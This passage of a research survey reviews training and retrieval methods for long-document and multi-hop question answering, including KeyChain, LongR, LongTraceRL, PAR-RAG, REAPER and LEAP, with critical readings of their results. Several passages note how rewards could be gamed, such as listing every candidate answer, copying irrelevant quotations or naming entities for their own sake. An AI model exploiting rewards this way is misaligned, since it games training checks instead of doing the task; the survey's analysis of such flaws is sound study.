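Each KeyChain example starts with a multi-hop question from HotpotQA, MuSiQue or 2WikiMultihopQA. To leave out very easy and very hard questions, the researchers had a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model answer each one eight times and dropped those it always or never got right. This left 72,000 of the 277,000 questions. They padded each question's paragraphs with unrelated ones to about 16,000 tokens. A program then scattered pairs of random 32-character keys through the text. Each key leads to the next, and the last key in a chain leads to a question. One chain ends in the true question, and the others end in false ones from elsewhere in the datasets.

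Here is a simplified version of an example from the paper, with shortened keys and some invented links.

| Place in the text | Key | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| Document 3 | bdd6 | 23b8 |
| Document 21 | 23b8 | bd9c |
| Document 47 | bd9c | 972a |
| Document 10 | 972a | After whom did Matt Groening name Milhouse, the *Simpsons* character in a song by Allie Goertz? |
| Document 5 | 9a1d | b74d |
| Document 30 | b74d | In which country was the director of a certain film born? |

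The model receives the starting key, bdd6, and an instruction to find the correct question and then answer it. It must follow the keys through documents 3, 21, 47 and 10, then search the same text for facts about Milhouse. The answer is Richard Nixon, whose middle name was Milhous. A model that follows the other chain will answer the wrong question.

The prompt therefore specifies the first step, and following the keys requires only exact lookup. Any planning of how to answer the recovered question is up to the model.

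KeyChain questions make up 7,500 of the roughly 21,000 training examples. The rest are ordinary multi-hop questions, maths problems and retrieval exercises. Training for the 7-billion-parameter (7B) model left out KeyChain questions at first because they were too hard for it. The final stage trained both models only on questions that they did not yet answer correctly every time.

### A reward that checks only the answer

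The model puts its final answer in a box. If a is the reference answer and y the boxed one, the reward is

r = 1 if y contains a or a contains y, and 0 otherwise

Both "Nixon" and "President Richard Nixon" therefore receive the full reward. Taken literally, the rule would also give the full reward to a list of every American president, and to "unknown" when the reference answer is "no", because "unknown" contains "no".

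Training uses GRPO with eight attempts per question, which can make planning more common without rewarding it directly. Suppose four attempts begin with a plan and three of them are right, while only one of the four without a plan is right. GRPO then gives each right answer an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. The advantages total +2 for the planned attempts and −2 for the others, so training makes planning more likely. This works only if the model already plans sometimes and planning already helps it answer correctly.

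The researchers trained the 7B model with four reward rules. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on five sets of questions about long documents.

| Reward rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Word overlap (F1) | 65.1 |
| Another model judges the answer | 65.2 |
| Exact match | 69.2 |
| Either answer contains the other | 72.4 |

The model judge's figure should apparently be 66.9, the average of its five listed scores. Exact match did slightly better than the containment rule on 2WikiMultihopQA and MuSiQue. The containment rule's advantage came almost entirely from NarrativeQA, which asks about books and film scripts, and QASPER, which asks about research papers. Answers in these two datasets can take many forms, so exact match probably rejected more correct ones.

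### What the models gained

The next table gives the 7B model's accuracy in per cent. For the middle column, Wang and colleagues replaced the KeyChain questions with the same number of ordinary long-document questions.

| Dataset | Before training | Trained without KeyChain | Trained with KeyChain |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 69.5 | 80.3 | 83.1 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 50.5 | 84.7 | 91.1 |
| MuSiQue | 34.0 | 58.5 | 65.6 |
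| NarrativeQA | 44.5 | 53.0 | 58.4 |
| QASPER | 46.0 | 54.5 | 63.6 |
| Average | 48.9 | 66.2 | 72.4 |

Reinforcement learning without KeyChain provides 17.3 points of the 23.5-point gain, and KeyChain adds the other 6.2. KeyChain helps most on QASPER, which supplied no training questions, so the model learned more than the style of its training sets.

The 14B model's score rose from 53.1% to 74.2%, close to the scores of two much larger reasoning models from early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini (74.5%) and DeepSeek-R1 (74.9%). The comparison may favor the smaller model, because three of the five datasets also supplied its training questions. On LongBench v2, a multiple-choice test on other long documents, its score rose from 35.3% to 42.3%, still below o3-mini's 46.4%.

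The gains carried over to texts much longer than those in training. On RULER, a set of artificial retrieval and tracking tasks, the 7B model's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 69.4 to 76.8 and the 14B model's from 73.6 to 79.9. Both models still scored much higher at 16,000 tokens (93.4 and 95.4). On NarrativeQA, the 7B model gained about as much on texts of 32,000 to 64,000 tokens as on those under 16,000.

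### How the reasoning changed

Wang and colleagues describe the new pattern as plan, retrieve, reason and recheck. They compare how the 7B model, trained with and without KeyChain, answered a question about the main destination of the space missions that Gary L. Bennett worked on. The KeyChain model's response began with a plan to identify the missions and then find their destinations. It found Voyager, Galileo and Ulysses, quoted a sentence saying that Ulysses was built to orbit the Sun, went back to check the other two, and answered "the Sun", which matches the reference answer. The model trained without KeyChain also began by listing the missions and quoted the same sentence about Ulysses, but it then treated Jupiter as that probe's destination and answered "Jupiter".

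This pair is weaker evidence than it looks because the question is ambiguous. Voyager and Galileo both went to Jupiter, so "Jupiter" is a reasonable answer. The KeyChain model's recheck found this ambiguity, but the model still chose the Sun. It also quoted several passages about unrelated missions, then took the destinations of Voyager and Galileo from memory.

In a second, clearer pair, the task was to list every variable with the value 92018 in a text where variables copy their values from one another. The KeyChain model followed the assignments one by one and found all five. The other model included a wrong variable and missed a correct one. But following a chain of assignments is very similar to following a chain of keys, so this shows practice at tracing more than a general habit of planning.

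The paper illustrates the pattern with a few such traces but gives no count of how often each model plans. Wan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *QwenLong-L1*, used DeepSeek-V3 to count four behaviours in the reasoning of models trained on long documents: setting subgoals, consulting the text, backtracking and verifying. All four became more common during reinforcement learning, as accuracy rose. Fine-tuning on another model's reasoning also made them more common, but without a matching improvement in accuracy, so a model can pick up the wording of a plan without getting the benefit.

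### Planning or harder training data?

The KeyChain ablation changed several things at once. KeyChain questions are harder than ordinary ones, have slightly longer texts, and give practice in exact lookup. Any of these could explain the 6.2-point difference.

Training a third model on questions that are equally hard but not hidden could separate them. The prompt would state the question at the start, and the chain of keys would lead to a code that the model must give along with its answer. The model would still have to trace keys through a long text, but it would know from the outset what to look for. If it also reached about 72%, hiding the question would not have mattered.

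A more direct test would start the ordinary model's reasoning with a plan written by the KeyChain model, and make the KeyChain model begin without a plan, while allowing both the same number of tokens. If plans cause the improvement, the ordinary model should get better and the KeyChain model should get worse. Wang and colleagues ran neither test.

Later work suggests that the training data is a large part of the explanation. *Beyond Reward Engineering* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared KeyChain with a varied set of 14,069 examples, of which only 654 hid the question behind keys. The others included maths problems with their numbers scattered through a long document and questions that compare facts about many people. *LongTraceRL* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also retested the KeyChain data. The first three rows of the table come from *Beyond Reward Engineering* and the last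 three from *LongTraceRL*, which averaged a different set of benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | KeyChain data | Varied data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 53.4 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.9 | 52.1 | 53.1 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.8 | 64.6 | 68.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 53.3 | 53.3 | – |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 42.7 | 40.1 | – |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.5 | 63.3 | – |

All three models did better when trained on the varied data than on KeyChain, even though the reward still depended only on the answer. When Xu and colleagues added a reward for coherent reasoning in a shorter training run, the 4B model's average fell from 57.6 to 56.3.

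With KeyChain, the same 4B model gained almost five points in one study and nothing in the other. On FRAMES, which both groups used, its score rose from 77.6 to 82.4 in the first study and fell from 76.7 to 75.8 in the second, so the choice of benchmarks doesn't explain the difference. The groups used different learning rates and rules for scoring answers, and either could matter. All of these models could already reason at length before training, so they had less to learn about planning than Qwen2.5 did.

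### When the answer is too weak a signal

A reward for the answer alone can fail if a question depends on many passages. Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, prove that the training signal for using a particular passage is at most

p(1 − p) · δ · Pr(the other necessary passages are also in use)

Here p is the probability that the model uses the passage, and δ is the most that the passage can add to the expected reward. Suppose a question needs four passages, the model uses each independently with probability 0.2, and δ is 1. The probability that the model uses the other three is 0.2³ = 0.008, so the signal is at most 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.008 = 0.0013. A separate reward of 0.1 for using the passage adds 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.016, about 12 times as much.

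Their system asks the model to list the numbers of the relevant passages before it answers, and rewards a correct list. A 14B version of Qwen2.5 scored 40.2% on LongBench v2 before training, 39.8% after training with the answer reward alone, and 46.5% with both rewards. LoongRL may have avoided the problem because its questions need only a few paragraphs and because it dropped the questions that the 32B model never solved.

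LongR rewards quotations, so nobody has to mark the relevant passages in advance. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, prompt the model to alternate between reasoning and copying exact text from the document. A frozen 4B model then measures how predictable each quotation is. If L₀ is its average surprise per token when it sees only the quotation, and L₁ its surprise when it also has the question and document, the reward is

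1 − L₁/L₀

A quotation with L₀ = 4 and L₁ = 1 scores 0.75. A stock phrase with L₀ = 1.2 and L₁ = 1 scores only 0.17, because it was easy to predict anyway. The system averages these scores over all the quotations and adds the average to the rewards for format and a correct answer.

The table gives scores in per cent. The models in the "before" column had already had some general fine-tuning.

| Test and model | Before reinforcement learning | Answer reward only | LongR |
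|---|---|---|---|
| LongBench v2, Qwen3-4B | 25.7 | 30.4 | 35.4 |
| LongBench v2, Qwen3-8B | 26.6 | 32.8 | 36.2 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B | 57.2 | 57.9 | 60.7 |
| RULER at 128,000 tokens, Qwen3-8B | 48.0 | 54.9 | 61.5 |

LongR gains more than nine points on LongBench v2, starting from a score barely above the 25% expected from guessing. It beats training with the answer reward alone by 3.4 points for the 8B model and 5.0 for the 4B. The prompt for the answer-only models did not ask for quotations, so the new reward may not account for the whole lead. But how the reward measures predictability clearly matters. When Yu and colleagues used the difference L₀ − L₁ instead of the ratio, the 8B model scored only 32.4%.

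The formula doesn't measure whether a quotation helps answer the question. An irrelevant sentence full of unusual names is hard to predict without the document and easy to predict with it, so copying it could earn a high reward.

LongTraceRL checks the reasoning against a list of intermediate facts. Lin and colleagues followed links between Wikipedia pages to create 2,815 questions of eight hops each, and recorded the people, places and things along the way. They also had a search agent try to answer each question, and used the pages it opened but did not cite as the hardest distractors in training texts of up to 128,000 tokens.

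A wrong answer earns nothing. A right answer earns

0.7 + 0.3 · (share of the listed entities that it mentions ÷ the highest share in its group)

If one correct attempt names all eight entities and another names four, the first earns 1 and the second 0.85. This favours full reasoning over shortcuts that happen to reach the right answer. In one of the paper's examples, a model correctly answered "Moroccan-Swedish" although it had relied on the song "Love Game" instead of "Just Dance", which the chain required. The entity list resembles the entity chains used for summaries, but here it is used to score the text afterwards, and the model never sees it.

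With the entity reward, Qwen3-4B's average over five benchmarks rose from 53.3 to 59.0. Training on the same questions and texts with an answer-only reward raised it only to 53.7, so the harder data alone barely helped this model. With the entity reward but random distractors, the average was 55.7, so the choice of distractors also mattered. The 8B model gained 1.1 points and the 30B model gained 3.2. When Lin and colleagues also gave the entity reward to wrong answers, the 4B model's average fell from 59.0 to 57.1. They suspect that it had begun to list names for their own sake.

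Further work extended these rewards to other parts of the process. *RecaLLM* (2026) rewards the model for finding the right text and limits what it can write while quoting, so that the quotations stay faithful to the document. *Evidence-State Rewards for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) describes a reward for actions that improve the model's store of evidence, and *Highlight-Then-Summarize* (2026) adds one for summarising the evidence with the question in mind.

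### Records designed for the question

LiteCoST makes the plan explicit by having the model design a small table or graph for each question and fill it in from the documents. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Document QA with Chain-of-Structured-Thought and Fine-Tuned SLMs*, trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters to do this. For the earlier question about whether research spending grew faster than revenue, the records might be:

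| Item | Year | Amount (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Last year | 400 |
| Revenue | This year | 440 |
| Research spending | Last year | 50 |
| Research spending | This year | 58 |

A question about who signed the report would need columns for names and roles. The columns are the plan, and the rows hold the evidence, converted to the same units. GPT-4o then writes the answer from the records. The method doesn't cover open-ended questions about stories because their answers don't fit into a table.

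A strong model writes example records with the steps that led to them, and the small models first learn to plan by reproducing both. They are then trained with GRPO, which gives rewards for format, for correct records and for each step that agrees with the example.

The researchers tested the system on Loong, a benchmark of questions about several long documents that is unrelated to LoongRL. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100. The table gives average scores. GPT-4o wrote the final answer in every case.

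| Model that extracts the records | Finance | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, before training | 49.4 | 30.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, LiteCoST | 77.0 | 45.5 |
| Qwen2 7B, before training | 62.1 | 38.1 |
| Qwen2 7B, LiteCoST | 79.9 | 44.9 |
| GPT-4o | 79.3 | 42.1 |

On the finance questions, the trained Qwen model matched GPT-4o's average score and extracted the records in about 12 seconds, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. But it led to fewer perfect answers, 48% compared with 54%. The reward for correct steps added 1.4 points for Llama and 2.5 for Qwen, while the reward for format and correct records added about 4.5 for each.

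Good records also help larger models. GPT-4o scored nine points higher on Loong when it answered from records it had extracted itself than when it answered from the full documents. People can check a table against its sources more easily than they can check a long chain of thought, although a missing row may be harder to notice than a wrong one.

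## Planning what to look up and what to check

The systems for long documents start with the text that contains the answer. When a system has to find that text first, its plan also determines what it searches for. For a multi-hop question, a single search with the original wording often misses the second fact, because the question doesn't contain the name needed to find it.

*Plan×RAG* (Verma, Midigeshi and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from HotpotQA. The question is what year the coach who led the 2007 South Carolina Gamecocks football team in his third season was born. A search using the question's words is likely to find pages about the team, which name Steve Spurrier. His birth year is more likely to be on a page about him, which may rank too low for the model to see. Self-RAG, a model trained to decide when to search, answered 1960. Plan×RAG first found the coach's name, put it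 into a later question and correctly answered 1945.

In *Only Ask What You Don't Know*, Chou, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the top ten passages from a first search included an average of 61% of those needed on three multi-hop datasets, and the share fell as the number of hops grew. A second search can therefore help a lot. On 2WikiMultihopQA, when the system in *PRO-Step* (2026) was allowed two searches instead of one, its F1 rose from 21.2 to 43.6 and the share of questions it finished rose from 36.6% to 77.5%. If unfinished questions count as zero, its F1 on finished questions was about the same with one search (58) as with two (56), so the second search mainly let it answer more questions.

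Planning searches helps only when a question needs more than one. With Llama 3 8B writing the answers, Plan×RAG raised accuracy on HotpotQA to 35.7%, from 25.5% with ordinary retrieval. On PopQA, whose questions need only one fact, Plan×RAG scored 36.1% and ordinary retrieval scored 36.5%. GPT-4o wrote the plans, so some of the gain on HotpotQA may come from the stronger model.

### Searching from an outline

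Godbole, Monath and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of Plan-based Retrieval for Grounded Text Generation*, used an outline to decide what to search for. Their system receives a name and writes a short biography or an account of an event:

1. It searches the web for the name.
2. The model reads the results and writes an outline, with instructions for each paragraph.
3. For each paragraph, the model lists the questions it would want answered.
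4. The system searches the web for those questions.
5. The model writes the text from what the searches found.

One outline about the pharaoh Ramesses IV had paragraphs on his reign, his father's assassination and his burial. A question about where he was first buried could then lead to a page that a search for his name had missed.

The last step has two versions. In version A, the writing model receives the search results in the same prompt format used by a system that searches only once. In version B, another model extracts an answer to each question, and the writing model receives question-answer pairs, much like the blueprints used for summaries. If the extracting model isn't confident of any answer, the writing model receives a note to skip that question.

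The tests used names that the models would know to different degrees: 81 people and 233 events with Wikipedia pages, 106 researchers on conference committees, most without Wikipedia pages, and 52 news events from August 2023, after the models' training data ended. A classifier checked whether the retrieved sources supported each sentence. The table gives the percentage of texts written by Google's text-unicorn-001 in which every sentence passed.

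| Subject | No search | One search | One search, twice the results | Plan, version A | Plan, version B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People on Wikipedia | 0.0 | 63.8 | 58.7 | 76.5 | 70.0 |
| Events on Wikipedia | 1.0 | 68.7 | 67.5 | 88.3 | 82.4 |
| Researchers | 0.0 | 62.3 | 63.2 | 85.2 | 81.8 |
| Recent news events | 1.9 | 67.3 | 63.5 | 87.2 | 82.7 |

Version A had the highest score in every group. Planning helped with every kind of subject, but not consistently more with obscure or recent ones. Version A beat a single search by 23 points for the researchers, 20 for recent news and 13 for people on Wikipedia, but with the smaller text-bison-001, the gain was largest for people on Wikipedia, at 24 points, compared with 17 for both researchers and recent news.

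Obscurity made a clearer difference when the models had to write from memory. When text-unicorn-001 wrote without searching, web results supported an average of 26% of its sentences about Wikipedia events, 18% of those about people on Wikipedia, 13% of those about recent news and 8% of those about the researchers.

Planned texts were also more informative. Three people, two of whom co-wrote the study, compared texts without knowing which system had written them. They found the planned text more informative in about 55% of comparisons and the single-search text more informative in about 17%. They judged how many relevant facts each text contained, not whether the facts were true. The classifier doesn't check truth either, only whether a text is faithful to the sources.

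### Better searches or more evidence?

Doubling the results of a single search raised the score in only four of the eight combinations of model and subject, which suggests that the advantage of planning and searching twice doesn't come only from seeing more evidence. This control is imperfect because the planned system searches for many questions and may still retrieve more text in total.

Removing the outline is a better test. Godbole and colleagues had text-unicorn-001 write questions about the news events directly from the first results, then search with those questions as usual. Of the resulting texts, 68.6% were fully supported, compared with 87.2% with the outline and 67.3% with a single search. The second search therefore helped little without the outline, which made it useful by producing better questions. With only 52 events, the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

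In version A, the writer doesn't receive the outline, so the plan can help only by changing the evidence. Version B gives the writer the questions, and it produced longer texts that were less often fully supported. The notes marking questions as unanswerable did help. Removing those questions from the prompt instead of marking them lowered full support from 82.7% to 76.9% for texts about news events and from 81.8% to 79.2% for texts about researchers. Without the notes, the writer might guess at a missing answer instead of leaving it out.

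The planned system could also have scored higher because its texts were checked against more documents. To test this, the researchers rechecked the single-search texts about news events against the evidence from both systems. The score for those texts rose only from 67.3% to 69.2%, so the extra documents explain little of the difference.

More evidence can lower accuracy. With Plan×RAG, Llama 3 8B answered 31.6% of 1,500 HotpotQA questions correctly when given all ten passages found for each sub-question, and 39.3% when given only the passages that a filter judged relevant. Models also vary in how well they use evidence. When Mistral 7B wrote about people on Wikipedia, version A scored 16.0% and version B scored 25.0%, compared with 20.3% for a single search with twice the results.

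### Planning, acting and reviewing

PAR-RAG applies planned retrieval to multi-hop questions with short answers. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Credible Plan-Driven RAG Method for Multi-Hop Question Answering*, designed it to stop an early mistake from spoiling the later steps. For the question about the coach, it would work roughly like this:

1. Plan: before searching, the model lists the steps, which are to find out who coached the team in 2007 and then when he was born.
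2. Act: the system searches with the first question, and the model answers "Steve Spurrier", citing the passages it used.
3. Review: the system searches again, this time with the answer. It looks through both the passages and a graph of the people, places and things in them. The model then accepts or corrects the answer.
4. Continue: the model rewrites the next question as "When was Steve Spurrier born?", and the system acts and reviews again.

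When the plan is complete, the model writes the final answer from the record of questions, answers and citations.

The strongest baseline was IRCoT, which writes one step of reasoning, uses it to search, and then writes the next. Zhang and colleagues combined it with HippoRAG, which retrieves passages using the same kind of graph. The table gives exact match and F1 on 500 questions from each dataset, with Qwen-Plus as the model.

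| Dataset | One search | IRCoT with HippoRAG | PAR-RAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 45 / 51.6 | 63 / 72.6 | 73 / 78.0 |
| HotpotQA | 42 / 56.4 | 57 / 72.2 | 75 / 79.6 |
| MuSiQue | 15 / 20.6 | 29 / 38.7 | 40 / 51.0 |

PAR-RAG beat IRCoT by an average of 13 points in exact match and 8 in F1. On HotpotQA, it gained 18 points in exact match but only 7 in F1, so part of its lead may come from wording its answers more like the reference answers. It also used about five times as many tokens per question (10,081 against 2,024) and took 27 seconds instead of 5. IRCoT got no extra attempts to make up for the difference in tokens and time.

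Zhang and colleagues also tested PAR-RAG without its plan and without its review. Accuracy fell on every dataset in both cases, and they concluded that both parts are essential. But they removed the plan by making the original question the only step, which also removed the searches for all the later steps. The drop in accuracy without the plan could therefore come from losing either the plan or the evidence from those searches.

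Chou and colleagues retested PAR-RAG with GPT-4.1-mini on questions the model could not answer from memory. Their score averages exact match, F1 and whether the answer contains the reference. PAR-RAG scored 58.2, while the three systems that choose one search at a time scored 44.6 (IRCoT), 50.7 (Search-o1) and 51.7 (KnowTrace). KnowTrace used almost twice as many tokens as PAR-RAG, so extra computation doesn't explain PAR-RAG's lead over it. But on 2WikiMultihopQA, Search-o1 scored higher than PAR-RAG (72.7 against 69.1) and used fewer tokens.

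Their own system, GDP-RAG, searches with the original question first and then plans only for the facts still missing. It scored 60.6 and used 20% fewer tokens than PAR-RAG. Further tests show which parts of it matter:

| Version of GDP-RAG | Score | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 60.6 | 5,717 |
| Planner sees no passages | 60.6 | 6,857 |
| Planner may also ask about facts already found | 61.3 | 10,512 |
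| No notes on what the first search found | 56.8 | 6,491 |
| No review | 59.4 | 4,512 |

Letting the planner ask about known facts more than doubled the average number of steps, from 1.6 to 3.4, but added less than a point, so extra searching was a poor use of computation once the plan covered the gaps. The review step, which GDP-RAG takes from PAR-RAG, added just over a point and used about a fifth of the tokens. The notes mattered most because they carry facts from the first search to the final answer.

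### Whole plans or one step at a time

Comparing PAR-RAG with IRCoT can't show whether it is better to plan every search in advance, because the two differ in too many other ways. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) isolated that choice by giving the same tools to planners that choose every action in advance and planners that choose one action at a time, as ReAct does. One of their examples asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. A planner of the first kind would list four actions: look up Google's number of employees, find Instagram's parent company, look up its number of employees, and compare the two numbers.

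The tests used roughly 2,000 questions about databases and 1,000 based on HotpotQA, some combining up to five separate questions. With four models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3 Flash, the two approaches were about equally accurate, even on questions with long chains or many branches. Step-by-step planning used two to three times as many tokens.

The whole-plan system could write a new plan when an action failed. Otani and colleagues suspect that whole plans did badly in earlier studies because those systems could not replan. But the system replans only after a visible failure, such as a search that returns nothing. If a search returned the wrong parent company, the system would continue with that error. Otani and colleagues limit their conclusion to well-defined questions, and expect step-by-step planning to remain useful when a system has to explore before it can determine what to look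 for.

### A small model that writes the search plan

Speed is another reason to write the whole plan at once. *REAPER* (Joshi, Sarwar and colleagues, 2024) describes a planner for Amazon's shopping assistant, which has separate tools for product details, reviews, deliveries and customer support. A question about how much memory a Galaxy phone has needs only general product information, or none at all. If a customer asks about "my Galaxy phone", the system must first find out which one they bought. For "What time will my sheet pan arrive tomorrow?", the plan converts "tomorrow" into a date, then looks up deliveries of sheet pans on that date.

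REAPER, a fine-tuned version of Mistral 7B, writes a whole plan in 207 milliseconds. Claude 3 Sonnet, a larger model from early 2024, took about 2 seconds per step, so a two-step plan would take about 4 seconds, or about 20 times as long. Mistral was just as fast before fine-tuning, so the time saved comes from using a small model and calling it only once.

Fine-tuning raised the share of plans with the right tools in the right order from 72% to 96% on 600 test questions. Before fine-tuning, Mistral often invented steps. When a customer asked whether a tyre's tread depth was between 0.15 and 0.25 inches, it planned to look up the depth, check separately whether the depth was in that range, and answer yes if the two results were equal, though one would be a measurement and the other a yes or no. For the same question, REAPER planned a single lookup.

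Claude also added steps that the researchers count as hallucinations, though some were reasonable. When a customer wanted nut-free chocolate coins, it planned to search for products, read the reviews and, if necessary, check the ingredients. That plan is slower than a simple product search but might be safer for someone with an allergy.

The training data had to teach REAPER to plan without making it ignore its instructions. When Joshi and colleagues trained the model only on planning tasks and then removed a tool from the prompt, 77% of its plans still used that tool. Adding general instruction data and more varied planning tasks reduced this to zero. The final model needed about 6,000 shopping questions, while a pair of classifiers needed 150,000 to choose the right tools 94% of the time. REAPER's main advantage is therefore that it is easier to extend. The researchers did not measure whether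 its plans led to better answers.

### Choosing how to check a claim

*Can a Small Model Learn to Look Before It Leaps?* (Bao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, which plans how to check whether another model's answer contains a hallucination. LEAP can plan to search the web, do a calculation or run code, depending on the claim. Most earlier tools follow the same procedure for every claim, usually a search followed by a verdict.

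GPT-4o mini produces the training data by playing four roles. A planner writes a strategy, an actor carries it out with the tools, a critic scores the attempt, and a reflector explains any failure so that the planner can do better on later claims. The score is

A = R − V − 0.1 · N

Here R measures whether the verdict was right, V is the critic's rating of the strategy, and N is the number of times the actor used a tool. If a right verdict counts as 1 and V is 0.5, a correct attempt with three tool uses scores 0.2 and one with six scores −0.1. The researchers kept only the 1,075 attempts with positive scores and fine-tuned small models on them. When a fine-tuned model checks a new claim, its critic predicts the score before the actor uses any tools. If the prediction is negative, the planner revises its strategy.

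One test claim about criminal law described an accidental death as attempted murder. HaluAgent, a fine-tuned detector with a fixed procedure, searched for the whole claim at once, found only general information and accepted the claim. LEAP first planned to look up the definitions of the three crimes in the claim. After its critic rejected this plan, LEAP checked what the law requires for each crime and found the error.

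With Qwen2.5-7B, LEAP classified 69.89% of answers correctly, 7.31 percentage points more than HaluAgent, the best baseline. HaluAgent had the same tools and learned from the same underlying data, so access to more sources doesn't explain the difference. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated and correct answers that each system classified correctly.

| Dataset | Hallucinated, HaluAgent | Hallucinated, LEAP | Correct, HaluAgent | Correct, LEAP |
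|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval (general questions) | 73.3 | 78.8 | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 51.0 | 85.9 | 59.1 | 51.2 |
| XTRUST (trustworthiness tests) | 76.1 | 80.7 | 50.5 | 50.9 |

Most of the gain comes from MMLU-Pro, where LEAP caught far more hallucinations but also rejected almost half of the correct answers. Rejecting more answers can't explain the whole gain, because the average of the two rates, hallucinations caught and correct answers accepted, rose from 55% to 69%. On the other datasets, choosing a procedure for each claim changed overall accuracy by only two to four points. This fits the idea that a fixed search is enough for simple facts but not for claims that depend on reasoning or calculation.

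Bao and colleagues also replaced LEAP's planner with a fixed procedure, which lowered F1 on MMLU-Pro from 75.3 to 55.0. But this version's scores are identical to HaluAgent's, so the two comparisons seem to be the same one. Removing the tools lowered F1 further, to 45.4, so a well-chosen procedure still needs evidence to check.

Detecting errors is also different from avoiding them. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, gets 20 wrong, and withholds every answer that LEAP rejects. At the MMLU-Pro rates, it would withhold about 17 of the wrong answers but also 39 of the 80 right ones. The share of wrong answers among the remaining ones would fall from 20% to about 7%, but the model would answer only 44 questions. To correct the mistakes, the system would still have to find the right answers.

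## Whether reasoning models hallucinate less on factual questions

A checker such as LEAP would have less to catch if models made fewer false statements. Reasoning models provide a large-scale test of whether choosing steps for each question reduces false statements, because they work out their own steps every time. But their reasoning also includes recalling facts, guessing and checking, and the main experiments on hallucination don't separate planning from the rest, so the evidence is about reasoning in general rather than explicit plans.

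Developers have reported conflicting results. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) notes that DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 did better on factual questions after its reasoning training, while OpenAI observed more hallucination in o3 than in the less capable o1.

### How the training matters

Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models with ordinary counterparts on the trivia questions in TriviaQA and the 4,326 harder questions in SimpleQA, which were chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. The models had to answer both sets from memory. The table gives accuracy in per cent for half of the models.

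| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA, ordinary | SimpleQA, reasoning | TriviaQA, ordinary | TriviaQA, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 | 28.5 | 76.8 | 79.0 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 | 6.7 | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 | 5.9 | 54.5 | 34.4 |
| Reinforcement learning only | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 | 5.9 | 64.1 | 58.5 |
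| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-LLaMA-8B | 7.2 | 3.9 | 63.2 | 47.2 |
| Fine-tuning only | Qwen3-14B | 7.8 | 5.2 | 60.6 | 62.3 |

All four models trained with both fine-tuning and reinforcement learning improved on both datasets. The three trained only with reinforcement learning all got worse on TriviaQA, by 6 to 30 points. The five trained only with fine-tuning, on reasoning written by stronger models, had lower averages over the two datasets, by 0.4 to 9.6 points.

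The order of training may not be the cause, because these are finished models from different companies with different training data. The Qwen3-32B comparison uses the same model with reasoning on and off, so it doesn't test the effect of training.

Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of hallucination, since a missing answer lowers it as much as a false one. About 18% of DeepMath-Zero's failures on SimpleQA involved repeating the same faulty reasoning, compared with 6% for a model with both stages of training. In one case, DeepMath-Zero repeated a false quotation from a television series until it ran out of space, so it failed the question without giving the user a false answer.

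The gap between confidence and accuracy followed much the same pattern. The researchers asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that agreed with the most common answer. If that share is 90% on a group of questions but only 60% of the answers are right, the gap is 0.3. On TriviaQA, the average gap fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for a GLM-4 model with both stages, but rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero and from 0.110 to 0.183 for Qwen3-14B. Asking the same question several times is therefore a less reliable way to spot errors in the last two models.

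Yao and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer would be right. They concluded that models with only one stage of training had partly lost this information. But nine of their ten accuracy figures for the classifier are identical to the models' TriviaQA scores, so the table probably contains the wrong numbers.

### Longer reasoning and the willingness to answer

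A hallucination rate can change for several reasons, as these invented results for 100 questions show.

| Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reasoning | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Longer reasoning, better recall | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Longer reasoning, more abstention | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Longer reasoning, more attempts | 43 | 37 | 20 |

Better recall and more abstention each halve the number of wrong answers, but only better recall increases the number of right ones. In the last row, the model attempts 20 extra questions and gets 3 of them right, so accuracy and hallucination both rise.

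In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) found mostly the last two patterns. They gave 14 reasoning models factual questions without search and varied how long the models reasoned. They prompted 12 of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to write "I don't know". The other two declined over 80% of questions with that prompt, so the researchers gave them one that didn't mention abstaining.

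On SimpleQA, the share of wrong answers rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b as their reasoning became more than eight times as long. Accuracy did not improve consistently. Of the questions gpt-oss-20b newly got wrong, it had declined to answer 95% at low effort. Grok-3 mini's share of wrong answers instead fell by 4.4 points at high effort, but 93% of the errors that disappeared became abstentions.

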